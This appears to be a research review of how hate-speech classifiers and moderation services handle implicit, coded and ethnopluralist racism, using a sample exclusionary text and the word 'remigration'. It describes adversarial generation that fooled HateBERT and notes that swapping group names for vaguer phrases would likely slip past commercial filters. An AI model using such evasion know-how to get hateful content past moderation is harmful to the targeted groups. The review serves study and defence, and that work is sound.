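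For some 14,000 statements, the team made GPT-3 compete against HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. GPT-3 writes a text piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations. The team changed how it scored each candidate:

0.5 × log(probability of the next piece) + 0.5 × log(probability that the classifier gives the wrong label)

When the examples were toxic, the second term favoured wording that HateBERT rated as harmless. In a trial on 125 sets of examples, this method fooled HateBERT with 26.4% of the statements, compared with 16.8% for ordinary generation. But it also made the statements milder, and people judged only 40% of the supposedly toxic ones to be toxic, compared with 68% for ordinary generation. Some of the classifications counted as HateBERT's mistakes in a dataset like this may therefore be correct.

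The team then trained HateBERT on the new statements and measured the result with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On *ToxiGen* statements that people had checked, HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.67. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise GPT-3's statements, and it improved much less on what members of hate groups write.

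Like C, the statements in *ToxiGen* avoid abusive words and can include praise. But a positive stereotype usually credits a group with a talent, such as for sport, and confines it to that role, while C uses praise as a reason to send people away. The statements also average only about 90 characters, which leaves little room for an argument like C's.

### What commercial services missed

Many websites buy moderation as a service, sending each post to a company's classifier and receiving scores. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services between March and August 2024 with more than five million queries. It used two datasets of mainly implicit hate (*ToxiGen* and the Social Bias Inference Corpus) and two of mainly explicit hate (Civil Comments and HateXplain). About half of each test set was hateful. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts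 each service missed and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless *ToxiGen* statements it flagged.

| Service | Missed: *ToxiGen* | Missed: Social Bias | Missed: Civil Comments | Missed: HateXplain | Wrongly flagged: *ToxiGen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9 | 25.1 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 7.2 |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 39.1 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9 | 42.0 | 28.1 | 10.3 | 16.4 |
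| OpenAI Moderation | Unclear | 53.4 | 25.6 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective | 75.4 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 1.2 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. OpenAI's miss rate on *ToxiGen* is unclear because the published figure is 33.2%, but the published accuracy implies about 54%. Google's miss rates were comparatively low, but it also flagged many harmless statements. In a set of 400 *ToxiGen* statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

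Perspective's miss rate of 75.4% is the highest in the table, but its AUC on the same statements was 0.83. It usually scored toxic statements higher than harmless ones, though most of the toxic ones still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Lowering it would have helped less on the human-written posts in the Social Bias corpus, where Perspective's AUC was 0.74 and it already flagged 22% of the harmless posts.

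Hartmann and colleagues also hid words from misjudged texts and measured how the services' scores changed. Names of minorities, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews", often pushed harmless texts over the threshold. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 1,086 misses and coded the apparent cause of each. Positive words accounted for 4% to 9% of the codes, depending on the service, and implicit hate for 19% to 28%. Another 7% to 12% were for texts the researchers did not consider hateful, so the labels behind some of the "misses" were disputable.

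These findings suggest that the group's name would probably raise C's score and the word "admirable" would probably lower it, though neither has much to do with why C is racist. If a writer kept the demand but replaced the group's name with a vaguer phrase such as "those who came after the war", C would lose the cue most likely to get it flagged. The researchers found that all five services had trouble with paraphrased names, though many of their examples were unfamiliar insults, not polite descriptions.

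The services' owners can change them at any time, so the percentages apply to 2024. Research systems have since done better on the Social Bias corpus. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged 75.4% of their test posts correctly and their own system 82.3%. Amazon's service had already reached 80.1% in the audit, although the two teams used different samples.

### Sorting comments by what a reader needs to know

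The system built by Wang and colleagues is designed around the idea that comments differ in what a reader has to know to understand them. It sorts them into three groups:

- *Shallow*: the intention is easy to identify from the words.
- *Targeted*: the comment contains a clue to a person, place, time or event that the reader has to recognise.
- *Context-dependent*: the meaning is ambiguous without the surrounding situation, as with a sarcastic compliment.

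A small transformer assigns each comment to a group and classifies the shallow ones itself. For targeted comments, a language model first explains what the comment might refer to, and another small transformer classifies the comment and explanation together. For context-dependent comments, a language model infers the missing background using written guidelines that the system has revised after earlier mistakes.

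Trained annotators applied the three categories fairly consistently, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.70 on two English and two Chinese datasets. On the *Latent Hatred* data, the system correctly classified 81% of the targeted comments, 68% of the context-dependent ones and only 64% of the shallow ones. Running the shallow comments through the slower procedure for context-dependent ones raised accuracy to 71%, but each comment then took seconds or longer instead of a few hundredths of a second. The accuracy on targeted comments may be somewhat inflated, because the system adapts to the test comments, without seeing their labels, before making its final classifications.

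C doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. It names its target, alludes to no event, contains no sarcasm and makes a plain demand, so an annotator would probably call it shallow. The paper's own example of a shallow comment also tells a minority to "go back" somewhere, though in openly degrading terms. C would then go to the small transformer, which receives no explanation. But to recognise C as racist, a reader has to infer the unstated premise about descent and apply a definition of racism that covers it, and the three categories don't account for either step.

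The system's published mistakes also involve misleading tone. The small transformer flagged a Chinese comment that admiringly called a video-game player a maniac. The procedures that use language models missed a sexual insinuation about a woman's promotion and a cheerful remark about how much somebody would enjoy a camp's facilities. The researchers blame positive words for both misses. An argument that begins with sincere-sounding admiration may cause the same problem.

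### Hostile arguments in reasonable language

*SoftHateBench* (2026) is the test that comes closest to C. It uses a program to rewrite openly hateful positions as seemingly neutral discussions that still lead the audience to blame or exclude the targeted group. It plans the rewriting with the Argumentum Model of Topics, a theory of how an argument gets from its reasons to its conclusion. This theory covers much the same stock rules as the topoi that Reisigl and Wodak look for. Relevance Theory, an account of how people infer what a speaker means, helps keep the steps of the argument coherent.

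The benchmark contains 4,745 of these "soft" texts about 28 target groups. Each text keeps the position of its explicit original, so researchers can compare how a system responds to the same position in different words, as one might with texts A and C. Trained classifiers, general-purpose language models and models built for safety screening all did worse on the soft versions than on the explicit ones.

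*SoftHateBench* is closer to C than the other tests are, because it uses arguments instead of single remarks, avoids abusive wording, and includes exclusion among its conclusions. However, it covers many kinds of hostility, and an argument that a group endangers public safety or burdens the health service can sound reasonable without praising anyone's culture. Its average results therefore don't measure how well classifiers detect right-to-difference framing. A classifier could also do well on the soft texts by flagging every argument for less immigration, including text E's complaint about housing, so a test for C needs harmless arguments on the same subjects.

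## Do methods for dog whistles and euphemisms carry over?

Because text C contains no abusive words, a moderator might try the tools that researchers have built to find hidden meanings in coded language. If a drug dealer writes "ice" for methamphetamine, anyone who learns the substitution can read the message. A dog whistle has a harmless public meaning and a second meaning for insiders. When a politician attacks "cosmopolitan" elites, most listeners think of well-travelled people, but some hear an attack on Jews, and the politician can deny having meant it.

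C is an open argument that names the group, who should leave and why. A glossary can explain "ice", or what antisemites mean by "cosmopolitan", but it can't help with C, which has no coded terms. The reader has to supply C's unstated premise about descent.

### Finding substitute words

Lists of banned words go out of date quickly, because people who want to discuss a forbidden subject invent new names for it. Many of those names are ordinary words, so a platform can't simply ban them. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, looked for new euphemisms by starting from terms that moderators already know. Their program works in four steps:

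1. Collect every sentence that contains a known term, such as "heroin", and blank out the term.
2. Have BERT, after further training on posts from the same forums, predict the missing word.
3. Keep a sentence only if a known drug name is among BERT's five most likely predictions. This removes sentences like "Why is it so hard to find ___?", which could be about almost anything.
4. For each word in BERT's vocabulary, add up its probabilities across the remaining blanks, and rank the words by their totals.

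For example, if BERT gives "pot" a probability of 0.2 in one blank and 0.1 in another, those two sentences add 0.3 to the total for "pot". A word ranks highly if it would fit where people usually write the name of a drug.

A second program identifies what each euphemism stands for. It discards sentences that use the word in its ordinary sense, then predicts which known term would fit in the remaining sentences. The team tested both programs on posts from Reddit, Gab and other sites, and checked the results against slang dictionaries and a list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

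| Subject | Correct among the top 10 candidates | Correct among the top 100 | Right meaning on the first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 36% | 20% |
| Weapons | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Sexuality | 70% | 19% | 32% |

These figures are better than they look, because random guessing among the 33 drug names would be right only 3% of the time, and some of the candidates counted as wrong were real euphemisms missing from the official list. But a moderator would still have to check every suggestion.

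The method did much worse on a collection of hate speech, where it produced many false matches for racial slurs. Zhu and colleagues suspected this was because people in that collection used slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swearwords, whereas "pot" always stands for the same drug. They didn't know whether the problem was fundamental.

The method might still help with part of the ethnopluralist vocabulary. If a moderator started from "deportation", BERT might suggest softer words that fit the same blanks, such as "return" or "repatriation". But officials, journalists and refugee charities use those words in similar sentences. The program also proposes only single words, so it would miss a phrase like "go home". And C already uses the group's ordinary name where the program would look for a disguised one.

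### Glossaries and what language models know

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents a glossary of 340 English dog whistles collected from academic work, news reports and online wikis. Each entry gives the expression's covert meaning, the kind of speaker who uses it and a real example. Most of the expressions come from the United States. The racist, antisemitic and transphobic categories have more than 70 entries each, but only two entries are labelled "xenophobic", so the glossary would be of little use for European arguments about immigration.

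The team then tested whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could identify the covert meanings. They put 480 forms of the expressions into 12 different prompts and read all 5,760 answers. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in only 8.5% of answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret, and in 54.3% when it included both a definition and the word "secretly". A platform screening posts doesn't know in advance which expressions to ask about, so the lower figure may be closer to its situation.

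GPT-3 also did better on expressions from mainstream politics (56.0%) than on those from the internet (29.4%). When asked to list dog whistles, it produced 45% of the glossary. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised articles that expose particular expressions. If so, it would recognise a dog whistle best after journalists had explained it to the public. Newer models have learned more, but they too can learn a covert meaning only if their training data or the prompt contains some trace of it.

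To see how dog whistles affect moderation, the team took 237 hateful sentence templates from *HateCheck* and filled in the target's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They scored the resulting 7,665 sentences with Perspective. Scores for toxicity and for attacks on identity were lower, on average, when a dog whistle replaced the name. This complements the finding by Hartmann and colleagues that commercial services are highly sensitive to the names of minorities. But the dog-whistle sentences are openly hostile and conceal only their target. C names its target and contains no open hostility, so a better glossary of names wouldn't change how a classifier scores it.

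Most expressions in the glossary, such as "bankers", also have a harmless meaning, which may be more common than the covert one. A dog whistle can also stop working once the public understands it. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, a television advertisement for George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on release from prison. Critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist. Judging by their voting records, the politicians who mentioned Horton in Congress that year were extremely conservative. Those who mentioned him later were more liberal, presumably because many were criticising the advertisement. A filter that still treated his name as a dog whistle would then have flagged mainly critics of the advertisement.

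### Deciding which meaning a writer intended

Context can often separate the two meanings. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested language models and 62 crowdworkers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The crowdworkers correctly judged whether one was present 66.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 85.0% of the time. The best model, an early version of Gemini given a few examples, reached 86.7%, but it identified the right expression in only 75.5% of cases and defined it correctly in 73.5%.

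The models did better on a narrower task. The team gave a model one expression, its covert meaning and about ten sentences containing the expression, and asked which sentences used it in the covert sense. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. Up to 96.2% of the uses that GPT-4 labelled as covert were in fact covert, but the method also discards many genuine cases, which lowers recall.

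The team then searched Reddit comments and speeches in Congress for the expressions in Mendelsohn's glossary and found about seven million matches. GPT-4 classified some 100,000 of these and marked 16,550 as covert uses. The team dropped the rest, roughly five in six, either because the use was innocent or because GPT-4's answers varied. A platform that relied on the glossary alone would have flagged those too.

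Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of the supposedly covert uses by hand and found that 85.3% had been labelled correctly. The figure rises to 89.4% if it includes expressions with a covert meaning that the glossary didn't list. Most of the remaining errors were what the team calls "referential speech", in which somebody refers to the covert meaning without intending to promote it. In 2001, for example, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney said Muslims were uneasy that America's "terrorist campaign" would become a war against Islam. According to the team, she was invoking the idea that Muslims as a whole are a threat in order to warn against it. GPT-4 identified the covert meaning but not her attitude to it. A classifier could make the same mistake with text F, which quotes C's demand in order to condemn it.

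This approach needs an expression and its covert meaning as input. A moderator could enter "go home" and explain that it may mean the removal of people born in the country. But that meaning is already explicit in C, which contains the words "including those who were born here". The model would recognise the meaning correctly and still have no instruction on whether the demand is racist.

### Work from 2026 on coded language

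Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tried to describe every way of hiding a meaning without relying on a list of known expressions. They define 11 classes and 33 subtypes, ranging from altered spelling to metaphor, according to how a reader recovers the meaning. They deliberately leave out the subject of a message and the writer's reason for hiding its meaning.

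Two annotators marked hidden meanings in 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The team had selected some posts because they contained likely terms and others at random. It then tested how well three language models found the posts with hidden meanings, with and without the taxonomy in their instructions. The taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%, and the share of such posts it found from 60% to 77%. The gain was three points for DeepSeek V4 and one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With two older, narrower taxonomies, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than with none.

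Even with the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with ordinary words and signs that have acquired a new meaning by convention. It found 71% of the posts that contained one. The far-right use of "remigration" would fit this class. "Go home" in C would count as a euphemism, but so would "passed away" for "died". Firoozfar and colleagues warn that a hidden meaning is not evidence of harmful intent, because vulnerable people also disguise what they write to protect themselves. They say that such a detector can't justify automatic enforcement, and suggest that a separate model or a human reviewer judge intent, target and harm.

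In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Wan, Li and Huang studied coded language in Chinese reviews of restaurants and other businesses on Google Maps, not in hate speech. Some customers hide a complaint inside an apparently positive review, often by writing characters that sound like the intended words, so that the owner and translation software miss it. A manual search of 5,391 restaurant reviews found only 19 cases. The final dataset has 7,744 reviews, of which 900 contain coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best of five models at detecting it, with an F1 of 0.78.

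The team also had the models guess how many stars each customer had given, and measured the average squared error. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.52 on ordinary ones. When the team replaced the coded words with their intended meanings, the error fell to 0.55, so the coded words accounted for most of the extra error. Decoding also reduced the error for three of the other models, one of them only slightly, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2.

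Nobody could run the same experiment on C, because a decoded version would be almost identical to the original. Wan and colleagues count text as coded only if its surface meaning differs from what the writer means and readers have to decode it. They exclude regional dialects, for instance, even those outsiders can't follow, because the speakers mean what they write. By that definition, C isn't coded, and neither are many of the right-to-difference arguments that ethnopluralists publish under their own names.

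### "Remigration" becomes a public word

"Remigration" is a good test for these methods because it has been a technical term, a far-right euphemism and a campaign promise. In migration research, it means the return of migrants to the place they left, usually by choice. German historians use it for the return of Jewish exiles after 1945. *Remigration* (2026), a history of the word by the German fact-checking site Faktenfackel, reports that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education now lists a second meaning, as a far-right euphemism for the mass expulsion of people from immigrant families.

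The best-known version of that idea comes from Martin Sellner, an Austrian Identitarian activist. In January 2024 the investigative outlet Correctiv revealed that he had presented it at a private meeting near Potsdam attended by politicians from Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. Days later, a jury of language critics chose "remigration" as the ugliest German word of 2023 and called it camouflage. At that point the word still resembled a dog whistle, with a harmless meaning for the public and a more radical one for activists.

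A year later, at a conference in Riesa on 11 and 12 January 2025, the AfD adopted an official federal election programme that included the word "remigration". *Das „Volk“ der Rechtsradikalen* (Bensmann, 2025), a Correctiv analysis published on 21 January, described an effort by Sellner's circle to make ethno-nationalist terms sound harmless so that remigration would seem normal. It also criticised some media for apparently going along with this. In April 2026, the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt put the word in its programme for government.

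On 9 September 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the AfD in parliament that remigration was "nothing other" than ethnic cleansing by skin colour and origin. Bernd Baumann of the AfD shouted that this was a lie and that nobody was demanding such a thing. When Merz said that Germany had to deport more people, his opponent Beatrix von Storch shouted that this was remigration. Two days later, the French-language journal Le Grand Continent reported on an AfD statement about using German rearmament for "offensive remigration campaigns" (Bloj, 2026, *L’AfD affirme vouloir mettre le réarmement allemand au service de «campagnes offensives»*).

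By November, the AfD was arguing about the word "remigration". Köpsell (2026) reported in *Der Streit um „Remigration“ spaltet die AfD* that an AfD member of parliament had backed Sellner's concept with the sentence "remigration is humane". The British politicians whom Barker studied had also presented sending people away as a kindness. Diemer (2026), in *«Millionenfache Remigration»*, saw the call to remove millions moving from the fringe of the party to its centre. But Friedrich (2026) reported in *Die Remigrationsfalle* that the party's co-leader, Tino Chrupalla, was urging a more pragmatic approach to migration, and that one of his advisers objected to building the party's identity around "foreigners out".

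### What a filter would catch

Supporters, opponents and reporters in these disputes all used the word "remigration", so a filter for it would flag all of them, along with historians of Jewish exile. It would also miss C.

| Text | Contains "remigration" | Calls for removing people because of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Merz's speech in parliament | Yes | No, he condemns it |
| A news report on the AfD's dispute | Yes | No |
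| A history of Jewish exiles who returned after 1945 | Yes | No |
| The AfD's official definition | Yes | Not as worded |
| Sellner's concept | Yes | Yes, where it extends to citizens of migrant descent |
| Text C | No | Yes |

A language model could use context, as Kruk and colleagues' method does, to exclude the historians' uses of the word. It would have more trouble with Merz, who uses the word in its far-right sense to attack it. This is referential speech, the main source of error in their manual check, so a moderator would have to judge separately what the word means in a post and whether the writer supports it.

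Even then, the scope of "remigration" would remain unclear. On its website, the AfD defines it as the lawful return of foreigners who are obliged to leave, and its 2024 position paper expressly rejects deporting German citizens. Faktenfackel's *Meint Remigration bei der AfD nur Abschiebungen?* rates this definition misleading, because the party's programmes also seek the departure of people living in Germany legally, including Syrians and Afghans with protected status. The fact-check also finds that Merz's charge of ethnic cleansing goes too far. German courts have also stressed that the word's meaning depends on context.

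Someone who writes "Remigration now!" may mean only foreigners without a right to stay, or may also want German-born citizens removed because of their ancestry. Only the second demand targets people for their descent. The rest of the post, or the writer's other posts, sometimes shows which is meant, but no glossary or language model can determine this from the slogan alone.

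## Have detectors been built for racist ideology rather than for abusive wording?

Several research teams have trained classifiers to recognise racist or far-right beliefs, whether or not the writer uses abusive words. Some wrote a theory of the ideology into their annotators' instructions, and others collected posts from websites known for it. None reports how often its classifier catches right-to-difference arguments, so any estimate for text C has to come from their definitions and tests on other material.

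*A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) looks for white supremacist ideology as well as hate speech. In explaining why, the paper mentions a user of the white supremacist forum Stormfront who advised others that they should be able to write about preserving the white race on other platforms, provided they didn't degrade other races.

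### Writing a theory into the instructions

Dávila Gordillo, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2024), in *Machines Do See Color*, studied tweets about Ecuador's indigenous people, mainly from the protests of October 2019. They adopted the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's view of racism as an ideology that sustains a system of racial domination, then reviewed research on Ecuador to find out how people express that ideology there. Their codebook treats slurs, insults that mention ethnic identity and calls for violence as overt racism. A tweet is covertly racist if it presents indigenous people as a lesser group in sanitised language, which usually takes one of five forms:

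- denying that a person or group is really indigenous
- attacking their abilities, for instance by telling them to get an education
- treating them as children
- presenting them as unclean, literally or metaphorically
- claiming that somebody else is speaking or acting through them, as when a user calls indigenous protesters stooges

Two hired coders practised on 1,000 tweets and discussed their disagreements. They then labelled 2,750 more independently and reached a kappa of 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the trained annotators who sorted the *Latent Hatred* tweets. The long training and narrow subject probably helped, since the coders only had to learn how people talk about one minority in one country. Of the 3,723 tweets in the final set, 28% were covertly racist and 13% overtly racist.

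The team adapted XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, to Ecuadorian Twitter. They added 20 expressions to its vocabulary, continued its training on 1.7 million unlabelled tweets, and then fine-tuned it on the labelled ones. One of the added expressions was "longo", a slur in Ecuador that the original model treated only as the Portuguese word for "long". The table gives the F1 score for each kind of racism.

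| Classifier | Overt racism | Covert racism |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single words | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| XLM-RoBERTa adapted to Ecuador | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A classifier that adds up word weights did almost as well as the unadapted transformer on overt racism, but much worse than the transformer on covert racism. With a clear codebook and consistent labels, a classifier can therefore learn to recognise a good deal of racism that doesn't depend on particular words.

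To check the adapted model, Dávila Gordillo and colleagues labelled 475 more tweets from the protests by hand. The model had flagged 260 of them as covertly or overtly racist, and 199 of these (77%) were racist. Only one of the 215 unflagged tweets was racist. Flagged tweets made up over half of this sample but only about 5% of the whole collection. If the 215 unflagged tweets were typical, the model would have missed roughly 740 racist tweets among the 159,000 it did not flag, although an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain.

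Text C doesn't fit any of the five covert forms. It comes closest to the first, which the team illustrates with a user who says that an indigenous leader is really a mestizo, a person of mixed ancestry, who dresses up as indigenous. But that user denies a difference, whereas the writer of C insists on one and praises the other culture. A coder who followed the instructions would probably label C non-racist. The method doesn't depend on the team's definition of racism, though, and the team encourages other researchers to substitute their own. Somebody could write Taguieff's account of differentialist racism into a codebook and train coders in the same way.

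The annotation instructions in *FASCIST-O-METER* (Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues, 2025) would give an annotator more reason to mark C. With help from political scientists, the researchers defined neo-fascism in the United States as a right-wing ideology that seeks power by radicalising part of the population against minorities, real or invented. They listed nine common talking points, including the glorification of the national past, the justification of social inequality, and demands to take rights away from minorities. A post counts as neo-fascist only if it fits the definition and contains at least one talking point. C demands that people born in the country leave it, which could count as a demand to take away rights even though C contains no insult.

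At the political scientists' request, the guidelines also explain terms such as "remigration" and "ethnopluralism", so an annotator who had read the guidelines would at least know that the doctrine exists.

The team drew 1,000 posts at random from Stormfront and from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017. Three American crowdworkers judged each post, and 611 posts were labelled neo-fascist. The team barred workers whose kappa had been below 0.2 from the last batch, but it doesn't report overall agreement, and it later found some wrong labels. GPT-4o mini performed best, with an F1 of 0.87 when given a few examples. The best fine-tuned classifier, a version of BERT previously trained to detect homophobia, scored 0.84.

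Those scores are less impressive than they look, because 61% of the posts were neo-fascist and a program that labeled every post neo-fascist would have an F1 of about 0.76. The test set also had only 100 posts. Garrido Veliz and colleagues give no separate results for the nine talking points or the glossary terms, so it is unclear whether the sample contained any ethnopluralist posts or whether the models caught them.

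*Detection of Racist Language in French Tweets* (Vanetik and Mimoun, 2022) presents a dataset of 2,856 tweets, collected by searching Twitter for a list of racist terms, mostly ethnic slurs. Two native speakers marked each tweet as racist or not (kappa 0.66), and a third settled disagreements. They judged 927 tweets racist, but their labels were not based on a theory of ideology. Some search terms were ambiguous. One, a derogatory word for Asian people, can also mean "held back", and it brought in a harmless tweet about activism held back by personal interests.

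The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.76. A simpler one that used only single words scored 0.75, which was not a statistically significant difference. A search for these terms would have missed text C. Classifiers trained on English tweets did much worse on the French tweets, but the English labels marked offensive language in general, so the change of task may explain part of the drop.

### Has the classifier learned the ideology or the forum?

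Labelling short posts for ideology is difficult. Yoder and colleagues report that annotators on an earlier project agreed poorly on whether tweets were white supremacist, with a kappa of only 0.11. Yoder's team therefore used weak supervision, which means labelling large amounts of text by a simple rule. They labelled posts from white supremacist sources as white supremacist and posts from ordinary sources as not white supremacist.

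The researchers gathered 4.3 million posts from Stormfront, Iron March, 4chan, far-right news sites, leaked chats and other sources. They removed posts of ten words or fewer and used a program to sort the rest into 30 topics. One researcher read about 20 posts from each topic, looking for at least one central belief of white supremacism: that hierarchies of race and gender are fixed, that white people's natural power is under threat, or that somebody must act to protect the white race. The team kept the six topics with the most such posts, which left 118,842 posts, 100,000 of them from forums.

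The labels are still rough. The researcher scored each sampled post 1 if it expressed such a belief, 0 if it was neutral or unclear, and −1 if it did not express one. The average scores for the six chosen topics ranged from 0.15 to 0.55. So even in the highest-scoring topic, at least a fifth of the sampled posts didn't clearly express the ideology, yet the training data labels them all as white supremacist.

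Labelling posts by website also creates a confound, a second difference between the two groups of posts that a classifier can use instead of the intended one. Regular users of a forum share jokes, abbreviations and favourite subjects, so a classifier trained to separate Stormfront posts from Reddit posts can do well by recognising how Stormfront users write. Testing it on more posts from the same two sites won't reveal the mistake. The classifier might flag a Stormfront user's advice on plumbing and fail to flag text C on Facebook.

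Yoder and colleagues took several steps against this. They chose harmless examples from sources similar to the white supremacist ones. For example, they used political discussions on Reddit to match the forums, and Discord chats to match the leaked chats. Where possible, they also matched the number of posts per year. They added 87,807 anti-racist posts, which mention many of the same minorities sympathetically. Most importantly, they tested the classifier on hand-labelled posts, with white supremacist and harmless examples from the same platforms. They also tested it on 1,798 quotations from offline propaganda, a source not used in the training data.

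The table shows the AUC for each kind of training label, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Each classifier trained on hand-labelled data was tested on a dataset that was not used in its training.

| Training labels | Tweets, first dataset | Tweets, second dataset | 4chan, 8chan and Reddit | Offline propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| By source | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
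| Both | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The classifier is unlikely to have learned only the style of certain forums, because it ranked propaganda leaflets so well. The gain from source labels is less certain. A classifier trained on a single hand-labelled set of about 2,000 tweets also scored 0.89 on the propaganda. Only 143 of the quotations were harmless, so small differences in that column mean little.

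The results on the second set of tweets and on the posts from 4chan, 8chan and Reddit are the most encouraging for detecting text C. Annotators of those datasets treated white supremacist ideology as largely separate from hate speech, so the classifier must have recognised something other than attacks on minorities. But this category includes open praise of Nazism, which is much easier to spot than C's regret that two cultures are dying. C doesn't mention white people or race, and it doesn't claim a fixed hierarchy. It would fit only the third belief, and only if the reader takes its "we" to mean white people.

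Adding anti-racist posts to the training data also made the classifier less likely to flag text merely for mentioning a minority. On 762 harmless *HateCheck* sentences, some of which quote hate speech to condemn it, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.2%. The classifier still wrongly flagged nearly a third of these sentences, so it could still wrongly flag critics like the writer of text F. The average AUC on the other tests fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.83.

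The other teams reduced the confound by taking their racist and harmless examples from the same source, but they didn't test their classifiers on text from other sources.

| Training data | Source of harmless examples | Tested on another source? | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about indigenous Ecuadorians | Same platform and discussion | No | Other countries and minorities; arguments that don't present a group as lesser |
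| Stormfront and Iron March posts | Same two forums | No | Ordinary social media; politics outside the United States |
| White supremacist websites | Similar platforms, plus anti-racist posts | Yes | Arguments that don't mention race; languages other than English; events after 2019 |
| French tweets | Tweets found with the same slurs | No | Posts without slurs |

Sharing a source doesn't remove every misleading cue. Garrido Veliz and colleagues found a slight bias towards the word "white" when they examined their classifiers' mistakes. The Ecuadorian model also tended to treat insults with unclear targets as aimed at indigenous people. Both tendencies may be harmless in the original data, where that reading is often right, but could cause errors on a platform where people discuss many other things.

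### Fear speech

Other researchers label posts for fear speech, which presents a group as dangerous, often in a tone that sounds reasonable. Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, define it as an expression meant to instil existential fear of a group because of its race, religion or a similar attribute. They studied posts from 2016 to 2018 on Gab, a loosely moderated social network. Four experts and 103 crowdworkers labelled about 10,000 posts, selected partly by keyword, as fear speech, hate speech, both or normal. They found about 1,800 posts with fear speech and 4,000 with hate speech, but their agreement was low (kappa 0.34).

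Perspective, the toxicity classifier, gave the hate speech an average score of 0.69, the fear speech 0.51 and the normal posts 0.47. A threshold that caught most of the fear speech would also catch many normal posts. These scores support the claim that fear speech is about as toxic as other Gab posts chosen with the same keywords, but not Saha and colleagues' stronger claim that it has almost no toxic content. One of their own examples of fear speech repeats a racial slur.

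The team then trained a BERT-based classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.63, and used it to find about 400,000 fear speech posts and 700,000 hate speech posts. To compare how far the two spread, the team identified 479 users who posted unusually large amounts of fear speech and 483 who did the same with hate speech. The fear speech users had more followers and were more central in the network. Users who posted neither kind of speech made up 21% of the fear speech users' followers and 18% of the hate speech users'. The fear speech users also reached people who posted neither kind more effectively through replies, reposts and mentions.

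This doesn't prove that the fear speech attracted the followers. The fear speech users also wrote more posts, 2.6 million against 2 million. Only about 4% of their posts were fear speech, while about 9% of the other group's posts were hate speech, so the fear speech users may have attracted more followers because their posts were less extreme overall. Experts who checked a small sample of the labels also found just over 70% of them correct. But the results suggest that a moderator who removes only abusive posts may leave up the hostile ones that ordinary users are more likely to see.

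Some of the fear speech comes close to ethnopluralist themes. One post complained that Germany was no longer German because 80% of the pupils in a school class were of other origins. Another, popular post reproduced Identity Evropa's warning about "illegal invaders" in San Francisco. Identity Evropa was an American white nationalist group that modelled itself on the European Identitarians. Its warning was about crime, though, and didn't mention a right to difference.

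Text C only partly fits the category. Its writer expects hatred and cultural death but blames them on two peoples living together, without accusing either people of being dangerous. C also demands removal, and the team found that calls for deportation were more typical of hate speech than of fear speech. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025), which studies posts on X and Truth Social, uses a definition that fits C somewhat better. It includes threats to a group's "values, or way of life" and restrained language that implicitly justifies exclusion.

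Greipl, Hohner and colleagues (2024), in *"You are doomed!" Crisis-specific and Dynamic Use of Fear Speech*, applied a more detailed scheme to German-language Telegram channels run by far-right groups, opponents of COVID-19 measures and conspiracy theorists. Coders placed each post on one of six levels:

- 0: no threat
- 1: a concern presented rationally, with little or no emotional or us-against-them language
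- 2: a threat that is hinted at or left ambiguous
- 3: an explicit threat, with its harmful consequences
- 4: the same, with a call to action
- 5: open hostility

In a pretest on 100 posts, two coders agreed on 94% of the levels, and four coders agreed 88% of the time on the simpler question of whether a post was fear speech. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. In a later sample, about 13% of the posts were fear speech, and two people who each marked 13% of posts at random would agree about 77% of the time.

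To keep the automatic classification cautious, Greipl and colleagues counted only levels 3 and 4 as fear speech. C could reach level 4, because it says that both cultures "die" and that hatred grows, then tells the group to go home. A calmer ethnopluralist argument for the same demand is less likely to count. If a writer argued that long-term coexistence tends to weaken both traditions, and that a policy of return would therefore serve everyone, coders might well put the text at level 1.

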